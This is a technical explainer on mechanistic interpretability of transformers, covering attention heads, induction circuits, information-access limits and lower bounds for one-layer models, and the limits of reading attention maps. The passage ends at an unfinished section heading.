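# Checking circuit explanations of transformers against the information each component can access

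## How a transformer moves information, and what a circuit explanation claims

A transformer is a neural network that takes a sequence of text and computes a probability for every possible next piece. Nearly all of today's language models are transformers. Engineers choose the architecture and the training procedure, but training sets the weights, which are the numbers that determine what the network computes. Nobody specifies in advance what those weights will do. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to work this out after training, by examining the network's internal values and intervening on them.

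A circuit explanation identifies a few parts of a network that together produce some behaviour, such as repeating a name from earlier in the text, and makes a claim about what each part receives, computes and passes on. An explanation can sound sensible and still rely on a part using information that never reaches it, or information that reaches it but makes no difference to what it does. Researchers can check for both errors, starting from how a transformer is wired.

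### Tokens, positions and the residual stream

A transformer works on tokens, pieces of text drawn from a fixed vocabulary of perhaps 50,000. A common word is usually one token, while a rarer one may split into several, sometimes for trivial reasons. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) note that "Ralph" is one token after a space and two ("R" and "alph") without one. A token's place in the input is its position, and the network keeps a separate vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, for each position.

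At the start, the vector at each position encodes little more than the token there. In GPT-2 small, a 2019 model from OpenAI, it is the sum of a vector for the token and a vector for the position's number. The network then updates these vectors layer by layer. GPT-2 small has twelve layers, each with twelve attention heads and one MLP layer (a multi-layer perceptron, which is a small, ordinary neural network). The heads and MLP layers are the network's components. Each component reads the current vectors, computes an update, and adds it to them.

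Elhage and colleagues' name for the running vector at each position is the residual stream. Since components only ever add to it, its final value at position *i* is a plain sum:

$$x_i^{\text{final}} = x_i^{\text{start}} + \text{(outputs of all heads at } i) + \text{(outputs of all MLP layers at } i)$$

Components pass information to one another only through the residual stream, and whatever a component adds stays there unless a later one writes something that cancels it. A head in the second layer can therefore affect a head in the ninth without any component in between relaying its output. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) accordingly describes the model as a graph with a connection from every component to every later one that its output can reach. This graph has so many connections that any explanation short enough to fit on a page leaves out most of them.

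After the last layer, the network converts the final vector into one number per vocabulary entry, called a logit. A function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total. (Transformers also rescale the vectors before each component reads them. Researchers commonly treat this rescaling as a constant factor and leave it out of the equations.)

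An MLP layer applies the same function at every position separately, so its output at the seventh position depends only on the vector at that position.

### One attention head, step by step

Attention heads are different because they combine vectors from several positions. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes the computation of a single head, which updates position *i* in four steps.

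1. The head multiplies residual stream vectors by three matrices of weights. This gives a query for the position it is updating, $q_i = x_i W_Q$, and a key and a value for each position it may draw on, $k_j = x_j W_K$ and $v_j = x_j W_V$.
2. It computes a score for each position *j* up to and including *i*, namely $s_{ij} = q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d}$, where *d* is the length of the query vector. The score is high when query and key point in similar directions.
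3. Softmax turns the scores into weights $a_{ij}$ that are positive and sum to one.
4. The head takes the weighted sum of the values, multiplies it by an output matrix, and adds the result to the residual stream at *i*: $\left(\sum_{j \le i} a_{ij} v_j\right) W_O$.

Suppose a head at the third position has scores of 4, 1 and 1 for the three positions available to it. Softmax turns these scores into weights of about 0.91, 0.045 and 0.045, so the head writes mostly a transformed copy of information from the first position into the third. The table of these weights for every pair of positions is the head's attention map.

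A head's queries and keys determine where it attends, and its values determine what it copies from there. Elhage and colleagues stress that these operations are separable, so one could record a head's attention weights in one run, hold them fixed in another, and study the copying alone. An attention map shows only the weights, so a reader can't tell from it what the values contain.

The restriction to positions up to *i* is called the causal mask. It means that the vector at a position can depend only on the token there and the tokens before it, however many layers the network has. GPT-2 and the other models that generate text left to right use this mask, but some models do not. In the masked diffusion language models studied in *Induction in Both Directions* (2026), which fill in blanks instead of always predicting the next token, some heads attend from a blank to the token on its right.

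Attention is the only way information moves between positions, because MLP layers, the rescaling step and the final conversion to logits all work on one position at a time. A transformer with no attention heads could only guess the next token from the current one. If the computation at one position depends on a token at another, some head carried that information across, perhaps with several other heads relaying it.

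### How heads combine

A head in a later layer reads from a residual stream that earlier heads have already written to. Elhage and colleagues call this composition and distinguish three forms, depending on whether the earlier head's output feeds into the later head's query, key or value.

In query composition, an earlier head writes at the position the later head attends *from*, and this changes which keys the later head's query matches. In key composition, the earlier head writes at a position the later head might attend *to*, and this changes whether the query matches there. In value composition, the earlier head also writes at the position the later head attends to, but its output becomes part of what the later head copies. For example, two successive heads that each attend to the previous token together carry information forward two places, though neither attention map shows a weight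 on the token two back.

Query and key composition change the later head's attention map, but value composition does not. All three can happen at once, and a single earlier head can feed a later head in more than one way.

### The induction story

The best-known circuit explanation concerns a simple kind of repetition. When a text has the pattern A B … A, the model should predict B. *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues, 2023) gives an example from GPT-2. Given only "N", the model spreads its probability over common continuations such as "athan" and "ancy". Given "Nathan and Mary went to the store. N", it assigns a much higher probability to "athan".

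A single head would have to attend from the second A to B and copy it, but it has no basis for giving B a high score. Its query comes from the second A, and the key at B's position initially reflects only B and its position. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) says the task takes two layers because B and the second A start with no information in common. The experiments in *Gaussian Match-and-Copy* (2026) support this, since single-layer models failed to solve a synthetic version of the task.

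Elhage and colleagues proposed a mechanism with two heads. In its minimal version, a previous-token head in an earlier layer attends from B's position to the A just before it, and writes at B's position a vector that amounts to "the previous token was A". An induction head in a later layer has a query at the second A that encodes "A". That query matches the key at B's position because the key now contains what the earlier head wrote, which is key composition in the terms above. The induction head therefore attends to B, copies it, and raises the logit for B.

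The architecture permits this mechanism, but a particular model may not use it. A head with the same attention map could work another way, and *Induction heads—illustrated*, a walkthrough of the mechanism, describes one that uses query composition. An earlier head attends from the second A back to the first A and copies its *position*. The later head uses that position in its query to attend to the next token, B. It attends to the same token as before and the prediction is the same, but the information passed between the heads is a position, and it enters through the later head's query instead of its key.

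*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) defines an induction head by its behaviour on repeated sequences of random tokens. The head attends to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current one, and it raises that token's logit. Both versions of the mechanism would meet this definition, so calling a head an induction head in this sense does not establish which version produces the behaviour. The two-head explanation remains a hypothesis, which Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues later tested route by route.

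### Three kinds of claim

The induction explanation makes three kinds of claim. The first is about components, that a particular previous-token head and a particular induction head matter and the model's other heads do not. The second is about routes, that the previous-token head affects the induction head through its key, while the query and value come directly from the token embeddings. The third is about information, that the key route carries the identity of the previous token.

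An explanation can identify the right components and route but misdescribe the information passed along it. For example, the earlier head might attend to the last several tokens and write a blend of them. The later head could then match on longer stretches of text, and "the previous token was A" would be a poor description of what it receives. Elhage and colleagues, correcting a faulty diagram in their own paper, found that two of their induction heads also relied on a head that attends to the last several tokens.

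The standard definition of a circuit, given in *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), is a subgraph of the model's computation, with components or features as its nodes and flows of information as its edges. This definition specifies the components and how they are connected, but not what information passes between them. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues state that localization, the search for which parts of a network matter, "does not consider what computations they perform".

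In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) write that software now does much of the localization, but people still do most of the work of explaining what the parts do. They gave AI agents 84 small transformers, built so that their inner workings were known, and asked what each of 163 components did. The best agent put 79% of components in the right one of five broad categories, but no agent scored above 0.59 out of 1 for the accuracy of its written descriptions. Choosing the right category is evidently much easier than accurately describing what a component computes.

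### Measuring the behaviour

Researchers test these claims by intervening on the network and measuring any change in its behaviour. A common measure is the logit difference, which is the logit of the correct answer minus the logit of a particular wrong answer.

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, used it to study sentences that introduce two people and then mention one of them again. In the main example, Mary and John go to a store, the text stops after "John gave a drink to", and the next word should be "Mary". Across 100,000 such sentences, GPT-2 small's logit for the correct name exceeded its logit for the other name by 3.56 on average, and the correct name had the higher logit in 99.3% of them. A difference of 3.56 makes one name about 35 times as probable as the other, since *e*^3.56 ≈ 35. The average probability of the correct name was only 49%,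 because many other words can follow "gave a drink to".

The logit difference ignores those other words and compares only the two names. A component that raises both names' logits equally, say by making any name more likely, has no effect on it. Since the logits come from a sum of component outputs, researchers can also ask how much each component contributes directly to the difference. However, an intervention could make both names very unlikely and leave the logit difference unchanged.

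The other common measure is loss, the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the token that came next. A probability of one half gives a loss of 0.69, and one in a hundred gives 4.6. Loss can be measured on ordinary text, without constructing sentences that have one right and one wrong answer. It suits induction because a model that can repeat earlier patterns should have lower loss when those patterns recur. But loss depends only on the probability of the true next token, so a component that only moves probability among the wrong tokens will appear irrelevant.

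### How researchers usually build an explanation

*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) distinguishes exploratory work, which generates hypotheses about a circuit, from confirmatory work, which checks them. Much of a circuit explanation comes from exploratory work, which tends to start with attention maps.

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues identified their previous-token head and induction heads by inspecting attention patterns. Wang and colleagues first used interventions to find heads that directly affect the output, then looked at where those heads attend. Three of them gave the correct name an average attention weight of 0.59, so the researchers hypothesized that these heads copy whatever name they attend to and called them "Name Mover Heads". The copying hypothesis held up well when they tested it. AI agents now use much the same process of inspecting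 attention maps, forming hypotheses and intervening. Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) built one such agent in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, and it disagreed with earlier researchers who had labeled a head in the model Pythia-160M a previous-token head. On 150 passages of general text, the head gave its highest attention weight to the previous token in only 42% of cases. A label that fits the prompts used in one study can fit other text poorly, and this problem is separate from the information that attention maps leave out.

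After naming the heads in a circuit, researchers often work out how they connect by elimination. Wang and colleagues asked what makes the Name Mover Heads attend to "Mary" and not to "John". Earlier heads could influence the Name Mover Heads through their values, keys or queries. The researchers set aside the values because the Name Mover Heads appear simply to copy the tokens they attend to. They set aside the keys because "Mary" comes early in the sentence, so its keys "likely do not contain much task-specific information". They then intervened on the queries and found four heads with a clear effect. This is good evidence that the queries matter, but the reason for ignoring the keys is a guess about what information has reached "Mary" by the time the Name Mover Heads read from it.

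## What a component can access, and when an explanation is impossible

Part of Wang and colleagues' guess about the keys at "Mary" can be proved. The second "John" comes later in the sentence, so the causal mask prevents any key at "Mary" from carrying the information that John is the repeated name. Few claims in a circuit explanation have a proof this short, but the same check applies to all of them, which is whether the component could have had the information the claim requires.

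### A definition of access

A component has access to a fact if the values it reads differ when the fact differs. To make this exact, take a set of inputs *D* and a fact *F* that varies across them, such as which name repeats. Write *r(x)* for the residual stream vectors that the component reads on input *x*. The component has access to *F* on *D* if

$$F(x) \neq F(x') \;\Rightarrow\; r(x) \neq r(x') \quad \text{for all } x, x' \in D.$$

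Full access means that someone with only *r(x)* and unlimited time could work out *F(x)*. Access can also be partial, when *r(x)* makes some values of *F(x)* more likely without determining which one is correct.

An attention head reads vectors at several positions, so the head as a whole can have access to a fact even when none of its individual keys does. The induction explanation depends on one key, the one at B's position, so that is where to check it.

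Access also depends on the set of inputs. Suppose a researcher uses only two sentences, one about Mary at the store and one about Anna at the school. Any vector that differs with the name also gives access to the place, even if no head has moved information about the place. Adding sentences about Mary at the school and Anna at the store removes this accidental access.

### Routes, probes and use

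A component can access another component's output only if the network has a route between them, and even then the output may carry no information about the text. The induction heads that Elhage and colleagues studied attend to a fixed start token when the current token has not occurred earlier. On texts without repetition, such a head writes the same vector every time, so later heads can read the vector but can't use it to distinguish one such text from another.

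Researchers often look for information with a probe, a small model trained to predict a fact from the network's internal vectors. If a probe succeeds on fresh inputs from *D*, the vectors carry information about the fact on *D*. If it fails, that is much weaker evidence that the information is absent, because the vectors may carry it in a form the probe cannot extract.

In *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, Li and Janson tried to predict the output of GPT-2 XL, a 48-layer model, from the vector at the last position partway through the network. They compared the tuned lens, a linear map from that vector to the final one, with a method that ran the model's own remaining layers. The second method replaced everything that later attention layers would write at that position with constants, so no more information could arrive from other positions. From around layer 35, it matched the full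 model's predictions with a loss below 0.01. The tuned lens did not get that close at any layer, even though the vector already contained the information needed from around layer 35.

A probe can also succeed by reading information that the network does not use. Li and Janson point out that the tuned lens might rely on features that merely correlate with what later layers add.

A component also does not use everything it reads. In GPT-2 small, a head's query, key and value matrices each reduce 768 numbers to 64, and anything all three discard has no effect on the head. Elhage and colleagues note that heads can easily write to separate subspaces of the residual stream and not interact. Finding out whether a component uses the information available to it requires intervening on its input.

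### Which information can reach which component

Three limits follow from the wiring of a left-to-right transformer:

- Because of the causal mask, a component working at position *i* has no access to tokens after *i*.
- A head has no access to the outputs of other heads in its own layer, which run in parallel with it, or to anything from a later layer. (In GPT-2, an MLP layer comes after the heads of its own layer and can read what they wrote.)
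- The vector at a position carries nothing about the tokens at other positions until some head has brought it there, apart from what the local token makes likely.

In symbols, let $t_i$ be the token at position *i* and $x_i^{(\ell)}$ the vector there after $\ell$ layers. Then

$$x_i^{(0)} = f(t_i, i), \qquad x_i^{(\ell)} = g_{\ell,i}(t_1, \dots, t_i) \quad \text{for } \ell \geq 1.$$

These limits are strong in the first layer, where every query, key and value depends on a single token and its position. From the second layer on, a key may depend on all of the text up to its position, so the architecture alone rules out only later tokens. Claiming a tighter limit requires evidence about what information the earlier heads moved.

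### The data processing inequality

The general principle behind these limits is that computation cannot create information about something that was absent from its input. Information theory states this as the data processing inequality. If a component computes *c* from *r* alone, then

$$I(F; c) \leq I(F; r).$$

Here *I(F; r)* is the mutual information between *F* and *r*, the average number of bits by which learning *r* reduces uncertainty about *F*. If *r* carries no information about *F*, neither does anything the component computes from *r*. An MLP layer of any size therefore cannot compute the previous token at a position to which no head has carried information about that token, and any explanation in which it does is wrong.

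The inequality also explains a set of errors that Elhage and colleagues found in one-layer models. Ideally, a head that attends back to "keep" would raise the probability of "mind" after "keep … in" and of "bay" after "keep … at". But the value at "keep" contains no information about which word the head is attending from. The head can change how much of that value it writes, but not the value itself. So if it raises the probability of both correct phrases, it also raises the probability of "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind".

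The inequality applies only if *r* includes everything that *c* depends on. If *F* is whether two fair coin tosses match, either coin alone carries zero bits about *F*, but the pair carries one bit. An argument that rules out a head's sources one at a time can therefore miss information that they carry only jointly. The inequality also allows a component to put information into a more convenient form, so if a probe fails before an MLP layer and succeeds after it, the layer may only have rearranged information that was already there.

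### A mechanism that one layer cannot implement

Take a one-layer model with attention heads and no MLP layers, and give it two strings:

- A B C D A
- C B A D A

In "A B C D A", induction predicts B next, because B followed the earlier A. In "C B A D A", it predicts D. According to the induction explanation, a head at the final position attends mostly to B in the first string and mostly to D in the second, then copies that token.

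The head's query depends only on the token A and position five, which are the same in both strings. B is in second place in both and D is in fourth place in both, so their keys are the same too. The scores for B and D therefore cannot change, and neither can the ratio of attention on B to attention on D:

$$\frac{a_{5,2}}{a_{5,4}} = \frac{e^{s_{5,2}}}{e^{s_{5,4}}} = e^{\,s_{5,2} - s_{5,4}}$$

The softmax total may differ between the strings because A and C have swapped places, but it divides both weights, so it cancels in their ratio. If the head attends to B three times as much as to D in one string, it does so in the other. This holds for each head whatever its weights, so more heads, wider vectors or better training make no difference. The key at B contains no information about which token came before B. The argument does not apply to a two-layer model, because a previous-token head can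 write "A" or "C" at B's position before the later head computes its key there.

### The behaviour may still be possible

A one-layer model can nevertheless get both strings right with a single head. The head attends from the last position only to the first, so it never attends to B or D. Its value raises the logit for B if the first token is A, and the logit for D if the first token is C. Changing the B in "A B C D A" to an E distinguishes this head from induction, because induction then predicts E, while this head still raises the logit for B.

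The head needs positional information. Without it, the final position would read the same five vectors in a different order, and the two predictions would be identical because a weighted sum doesn't depend on order.

With enough heads, one layer can do this for any finite list of strings. Rajaraman, Sundaram and Tesfaye (2026) proved in *The Head Complexity of Boolean Functions in Single-Layer Attention* that 2^*n* heads suffice to compute any yes-or-no function of *n* bits, which is about a million heads for 20 bits. They also proved that almost all such functions need at least roughly 2^*n*/*n*² heads. Still, no yes-or-no behaviour on inputs of a fixed length is strictly impossible for one layer.

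Training can produce such alternatives too. In *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers*, Adhikari (2025) trained tiny models on a simplified version of Wang and colleagues' task, with six names and 60 possible sequences. GPT-2 small handles the natural-language task with heads that feed one another across several layers, which is impossible in a one-layer model. Adhikari's one-layer model split its probability about evenly between the two names in the sequence when it had one head, but got every sequence right when it had two. Roughly, one head raised the scores of both names from the opening, while the other raised the correct name's score and lowered the repeated name's.

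*Attention with Markov* describes a similar substitution on synthetic text in which each token depends only on the one before it. Models with two or more layers consistently developed induction heads, which estimate from the context how often one token follows another. One-layer models could not do this and instead learned the training data's transition probabilities, though training often stalled at the simpler solution of predicting each token by its overall frequency.

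### A lower bound for induction in one layer

The two-string argument rules out a mechanism, but the lookup head can still produce the behaviour on a short list. *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task* (Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky, 2024) proves a stronger result, which rules out the behaviour itself for models that must give the right answer on every sequence of a given length. The proof counts the bits that a single attention layer can pass along.

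The argument starts from a game in which Alice has a string of *k* bits and Bob has a number between 1 and *k*. Alice sends Bob one message, and Bob must then give the value of the bit at the position given by his number. Because Alice doesn't know the number, her message has to distinguish all 2^*k* possible strings, which takes at least *k* bits.

Now suppose that a one-layer transformer can do induction. Alice and Bob build an input for it by alternating their tokens. Bob puts a question mark in front of the bit he wants and a 0 in front of every other bit, and the sequence ends with another question mark. If Alice's bits are 1, 0, 1 and Bob wants the second, the input is

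$$0\;\;1\;\;?\;\;0\;\;0\;\;1\;\;?$$

The token that followed the earlier question mark is Bob's bit, so the transformer's prediction at the end wins the game.

Bob can compute that prediction from a short message. In a single layer, the keys and values of Alice's tokens don't depend on Bob's tokens, and both players know that the final query comes from a question mark. Alice can therefore compute her tokens' share of each head's output without knowing Bob's number. For each head, she sends the weighted average of her values and the logarithm of their total weight. Bob adds the share from his own tokens and finishes the calculation.

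With *h* heads, vectors of length *m* and *p* bits of precision, the message takes *Chmp* bits for some constant *C*. It must also contain at least *k* bits, and the input has length *n* = 2*k* + 1, so

$$hmp \geq \frac{n-1}{2C}.$$

A one-layer model must therefore grow in proportion to the input length. Sanford and colleagues compare this with a known two-layer construction in which the number of heads and the vector length stay constant and only the precision grows, as the logarithm of *n*. *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025) restates the one-layer result as a limit on single-layer transformers whose size grows more slowly than the sequence length.

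The theorem is about scaling, and it rules out very little at the sizes people use. One layer with GPT-2 small's twelve heads and vectors of 768 numbers, at 16 bits each, has an *hmp* of about 147,000. For GPT-2's maximum input of 1,024 tokens, the minimum *hmp* the theorem requires is at most a few hundred, so it doesn't rule out induction by a one-layer model of this width on inputs that long. The ratio argument, which needs only five tokens, still shows that such a model could not perform induction by the usual mechanism.

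The proof also requires the transformer to have only one layer. With two layers, the keys at Alice's bits can depend on Bob's markers, so she can no longer compute her share alone. *Separations in the Representational Capabilities of Transformers and Recurrent Architectures* (2024) gives a reason to think that no similar argument will work for two layers. Small two-layer transformers can check whether Alice's and Bob's halves of an input are identical, but any message that let Bob reproduce that answer would have to grow almost in proportion to the input.

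With unlimited precision, *p* is infinite and the inequality holds trivially. *Lower bounds on transformers with infinite precision* (Kozachinskiy, 2024) uses a different technique to prove the first lower bounds for one-layer transformers with unlimited precision, but for other tasks. One of these tasks is finding *f*(*g*(*x*)) from tables of *f* and *g*. *On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture* (Peng, Narayanan and Papadimitriou, 2024) had studied it earlier by bounding the mutual information between a message and the answer.

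An assumption that a component lacks certain information can fail less visibly when the model has another source for that information. *Induction heads—illustrated* calls the query-composition version of induction impossible in models that keep positions out of the residual stream, but adds in a footnote that transformers seem able to rederive the positions.

### Are one-layer models sets of skip-trigrams?

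Elhage and colleagues underestimated what attention can do when they claimed that a one-layer attention-only transformer is an ensemble of a bigram model and several skip-trigram models. A bigram model predicts the next token from the current one. A skip-trigram model also uses one earlier token, for example to predict "mind" after "keep … in".

Elhage and colleagues argued that each head reduces to two tables. One gives the attention score for every pair of current and earlier tokens, and the other gives each earlier token's effect on the logits if the head attends to it. With a vocabulary of 50,000, each table has 2.5 billion entries, but they wrote that one can "simply read off skip-trigrams" from the tables. They acknowledged in a footnote that softmax makes each attention weight depend on all the available tokens, but did not return to this in the rest of the analysis.

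Adhikari credits Shlegeris with the argument that one-layer transformers can represent more than such models can. The counterexample has four strings: ACQT, ADQF, BCQF and BDQT. The model reads the first three letters and predicts the fourth. The fourth letter is an XOR function of the first two, with T following AC or BD and F following AD or BC. Knowing only the first letter or only the second leaves T and F equally likely.

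A set of skip-trigrams cannot solve it. The current token is always Q, so the logit for T minus the logit for F is a contribution *u* from the first letter plus a contribution *v* from the second, with any constant absorbed into *u*. Getting all four strings right requires

$$u_A + v_C > 0, \quad u_B + v_D > 0, \quad u_A + v_D < 0, \quad u_B + v_C < 0.$$

Adding the two positive sums gives $u_A + u_B + v_C + v_D > 0$, but adding the two negative sums gives $u_A + u_B + v_C + v_D < 0$.

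Two attention heads can solve it, with these scores and effects when attending from Q:

| Token | Score in head 1 | Head 1 raises | Score in head 2 | Head 2 raises |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −20 | nothing | 20 | nothing |
| B | 20 | nothing | −20 | nothing |
| C | 0 | T | 0 | F |
| D | 0 | F | 0 | T |
| Q | −20 | nothing | −20 | nothing |

On ADQ, head 1 puts nearly all its attention on D and raises F, the correct output, while head 2 puts nearly all its attention on A and writes nothing. On BDQ the heads swap roles. Head 1 attends to B and writes nothing, while head 2 attends to D and raises T. Head 1 is therefore active only on strings that start with A, and head 2 only on strings that start with B.

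The value at D is the same in both strings, so it carries no information about the first letter. That information enters through the keys, because B or A can take attention away from D. Elhage and colleagues say that only the value vector moves information between positions, but here the attention weights also move some. Someone who checked only the value at D would wrongly conclude that the head's output cannot depend on both letters. The ratio rule from the induction example still holds, since D and Q receive attention in the same proportion in both strings and only their combined share changes.

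Two heads are also the minimum. A single head's contribution to the logit difference is a sum with one term per position, divided by the softmax total. That total is always positive, so dividing by it cannot change the sign, and the skip-trigram proof applies again. Two heads have different totals, so putting their contributions over a common denominator multiplies terms from the first letter by terms from the second, which is the interaction XOR needs. Rajaraman and colleagues generalized this to parity, which is whether the number of ones among several bits is odd. One layer with *k* heads can compute the parity of *k* bits but not of *k* + 1, at any vector length and any precision.

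One of the framework's authors replied that the example was clarifying and that the behaviour is best understood as competition between skip-trigrams. The author compared skip-trigrams to proteins, which can each be said to have a binding affinity even though one can block another by binding more strongly. The author added that "independent" in the original text described the heads, not the skip-trigrams within a head, but admitted not having realized that competition could produce this behaviour.

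The two sides agree on the mathematics, and skip-trigrams with competition are a fair description of what a one-layer model contains. But accepting that description means accepting the main point, that the entries have no fixed meaning when read one at a time. In head 1, C has a score of zero, and it can receive nearly all of the attention or almost none, depending on which other tokens are present. A head in a language model could suggest related nouns in news articles but not in program code, where it would attend to Python keywords and write nothing. The table entries for the nouns would be the same in both cases.

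## What an attention map shows and what it leaves out

An attention map avoids one weakness of those tables because it records the weights a head gave on a particular text, after the tokens had competed for attention. But it doesn't show what information the head moved, though it is easily read that way. Strong attention from the end of a sentence to "Paris" doesn't establish that the head uses the city's identity, meaning that its output would change if the city were different.

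That conclusion depends on four assumptions:

1. The weights show how much each position contributes to the head's output.
2. The head attends to "Paris" because of the word "Paris".
3. The vector at that position mainly contains information about the word there.
4. The head does the same thing on other texts.

Researchers have found exceptions to all four.

### Weight times value

A head adds up weighted values, so a position's contribution depends on its value as well as on its weight. Suppose a head at the end of a sentence about Mary and John attends to three positions, and we measure how much each one raises the logit for "Mary" over the logit for "John":

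| Position | Weight | Effect of its value at a weight of 1 | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start token | 0.80 | 0.2 | 0.16 |
| "Mary" | 0.15 | 6.0 | 0.90 |
| "store" | 0.05 | 1.0 | 0.05 |

"Mary" supplies 81% of the effect with 15% of the attention, but on the map the start token dominates.

*Attention is Not Only a Weight* (Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2020) measured the lengths of value vectors after multiplication by the output matrix in BERT, an older Google model that reads text in both directions. In the head with the most variation, the lengths ranged from 0.96 to 12.66. BERT's heads put large weights on a separator token that marks the end of each passage, but the separator's vectors were short, so it contributed little to the heads' output. The more attention a head gave the separator, the shorter the separator's vector tended to be, with a correlation of −0.69.

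An attention head's softmax weights must sum to one, so the head has to attend somewhere even when it has nothing useful to contribute. Researchers call a token that collects this spare attention an attention sink. In left-to-right language models, it is usually the first token. *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (2026) reports that setting the first token's value to zero in every head barely reduced performance.

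The causal mask gives another reason to discount attention to the first token. The first position can attend only to itself, so if every text begins with the same start token, the value there never changes. A head that puts 95% of its attention on that token gets no information about the text from its value. More generally, if the weights stay fixed and one value changes by $\Delta v_j$, the head's output changes by $a_{ij}\,\Delta v_j W_O$. A small weight on a value that varies a lot can therefore convey more about the text than a large weight on a constant value, even if the constant vector is longer.

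A map can also make an inactive head look active, because a head that spreads its attention over several tokens writes almost nothing if all their value vectors are near zero. Sandoval-Segura, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs*, tested 14 language models and found that more than 12% of heads were inactive on average. Setting those heads' outputs to zero kept accuracy on a standard exam benchmark within 1% of the original. Looking only for strong attention to the first token would have missed more than 7% of the inactive heads. The average norm of a head's output was a better indicator of inactivity.

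Some sinks do carry something. Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks*, studied vision transformers, which process patches of an image and have no causal mask. They proved that if a head puts at least 1 − ε of its attention on one position, and its output has length at most δ, then the value *v* at that position satisfies

$$\|v\| \le \frac{\delta + \varepsilon V}{1 - \varepsilon},$$

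where *V* is the length of the longest value. With ε = 0.05, δ = 0.1 and *V* = 5, the sink's value can be no longer than about 0.37.

Two kinds of attention sink appear as the same vertical stripe on an attention map. In a large vision model, Fesser and colleagues found many sinks whose value vectors were less than a fifth of the normal length. Other sinks, mostly in deeper layers, had value vectors of ordinary length and added nearly the same vector to every patch. Setting the short value vectors to zero made little difference to the model's final vectors, but removing the contribution of the ordinary-length ones made a larger difference.

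### Why a head attends where it does

A high attention score means that a query matched a key, but queries and keys can encode many things at once. In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) present a method for finding which parts matched. Their earlier diagrams of information flow in Claude 3.5 Haiku treated the attention weights as fixed. For example, when Haiku completed "Aunt" with "Sally", a name from earlier in the text, the diagram showed information going from "Sally" to the prediction but not why any head had attended to "Sally".

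The method, query-key attribution, works as follows:

1. Train a sparse autoencoder on the residual stream at each layer. This is a second network that approximates each vector as a sum of a few features, which are directions that researchers label by looking at the text where they are active. Whatever the features miss is an error term.
2. For the position a head attends from, write the vector as $x_i = \sum_m \alpha_m f_m + e_i$. For the position it attends to, write $x_j = \sum_n \beta_n f_n + e_j$. Here *f* is a feature's direction, α and β are how active each feature is, and *e* is the error.
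3. Multiply out the attention score, which gives one term for every pair of features:

$$s_{ij} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{d}} \sum_m \sum_n \alpha_m \beta_n \,(f_m W_Q) \cdot (f_n W_K) + \text{(terms with errors and constants)}$$

4. Sort the terms by size to see which pairs of features account for the score.
5. Strengthen or suppress one of those features on the query or key side only, and see whether the attention and the prediction change.

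Kamath and colleagues choose which heads to examine by calculating how much of one feature's effect on another each head carries. This amount is the head's attention weight multiplied by the effect of its value and output matrices on the feature.

One prompt given to Haiku mentions "Aunt Mary Sue" and later stops after "Aunt Mary", which Haiku continues with "Sue". The heads that attend to "Sue" do so because of two matches between query and key features. A "Mary" feature in the query matches a "token after 'Mary'" feature in the key, as the induction explanation predicts. A "name of an aunt or uncle" feature also matches itself, which isn't part of that explanation. An attention map shows one weight on "Sue", so a reader can't tell from it that there were two matches. In the prompt about Aunt Sally, suppressing the aunt-or-uncle feature in the keys was enough to stop Haiku repeating the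 name.

For multiple-choice questions, Kamath and colleagues had a hypothesis that their earlier diagrams could not test. They asked Haiku when World War II ended and offered (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865. They suspected four steps:

- Some head copies the label "B" to the position of "1945".
- A "correct answer" feature becomes active at "1945".
- A head at the end of the prompt has a query that matches this feature, so it attends to "1945" and copies the label from there.
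- The copied label leads later heads to attend to the "B" itself.

Query-key attribution supported the middle two steps. A feature that is active when the model is about to answer a multiple-choice question matched the "correct answer" feature in the keys. A constant part of the query matched it too, so these heads tend to attend to correct answers on any text, and do so more strongly when the model is about to choose an option. Kamath and colleagues suppressed the "correct answer" feature at option B and added it at A or C, and report that the effect on Haiku's answer confirmed the mechanism. They couldn't explain how Haiku determines which option is correct, because error terms obscured the inputs from other positions.

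This mechanism requires the question to come before the options. A LessWrong post, *correct answer features cannot explain multiple choice*, points out that when the options come first, the causal mask prevents the vectors at the options from containing anything about the question. In general, no "correct answer" feature can then be active there, yet some Llama 3 models scored above 90% in either order on certain sets of questions. The post also found that nearly the same heads contributed most directly to the answer in both orders, and it concludes that the models mainly use some other mechanism in both. This second argument is weaker because different features can make the same head attend to the same place, so a shared list of heads does not establish a shared mechanism. The post acknowledges a similar limitation. The experiment on Haiku, with the question first, is still good evidence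 for that prompt.

Kamath and colleagues studied how Haiku answers whether a banana is yellow. They found some attention heads whose scores rise when the features for the stated color and for "banana" fit together, and others whose scores rise when these features clash. Replacing "yellow" with "red" in these heads' queries flipped the answer from "Yes" to "No". The comparison happens in the attention scores, so the attention weights themselves carry information, as in the XOR example. The study found no clear evidence that Haiku first works out the color of bananas and then compares it with "yellow".

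Kamath and colleagues' method explains an attention score, but the attention weight also depends on the scores of every other position. They still have to look for important competition from those positions by hand. Franco and Crovella, in *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models*, include this competition directly by subtracting the average weight on the other tokens from the weight on one token. They then find the smallest set of earlier components that accounts for the difference.

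### What earlier heads have written at a position

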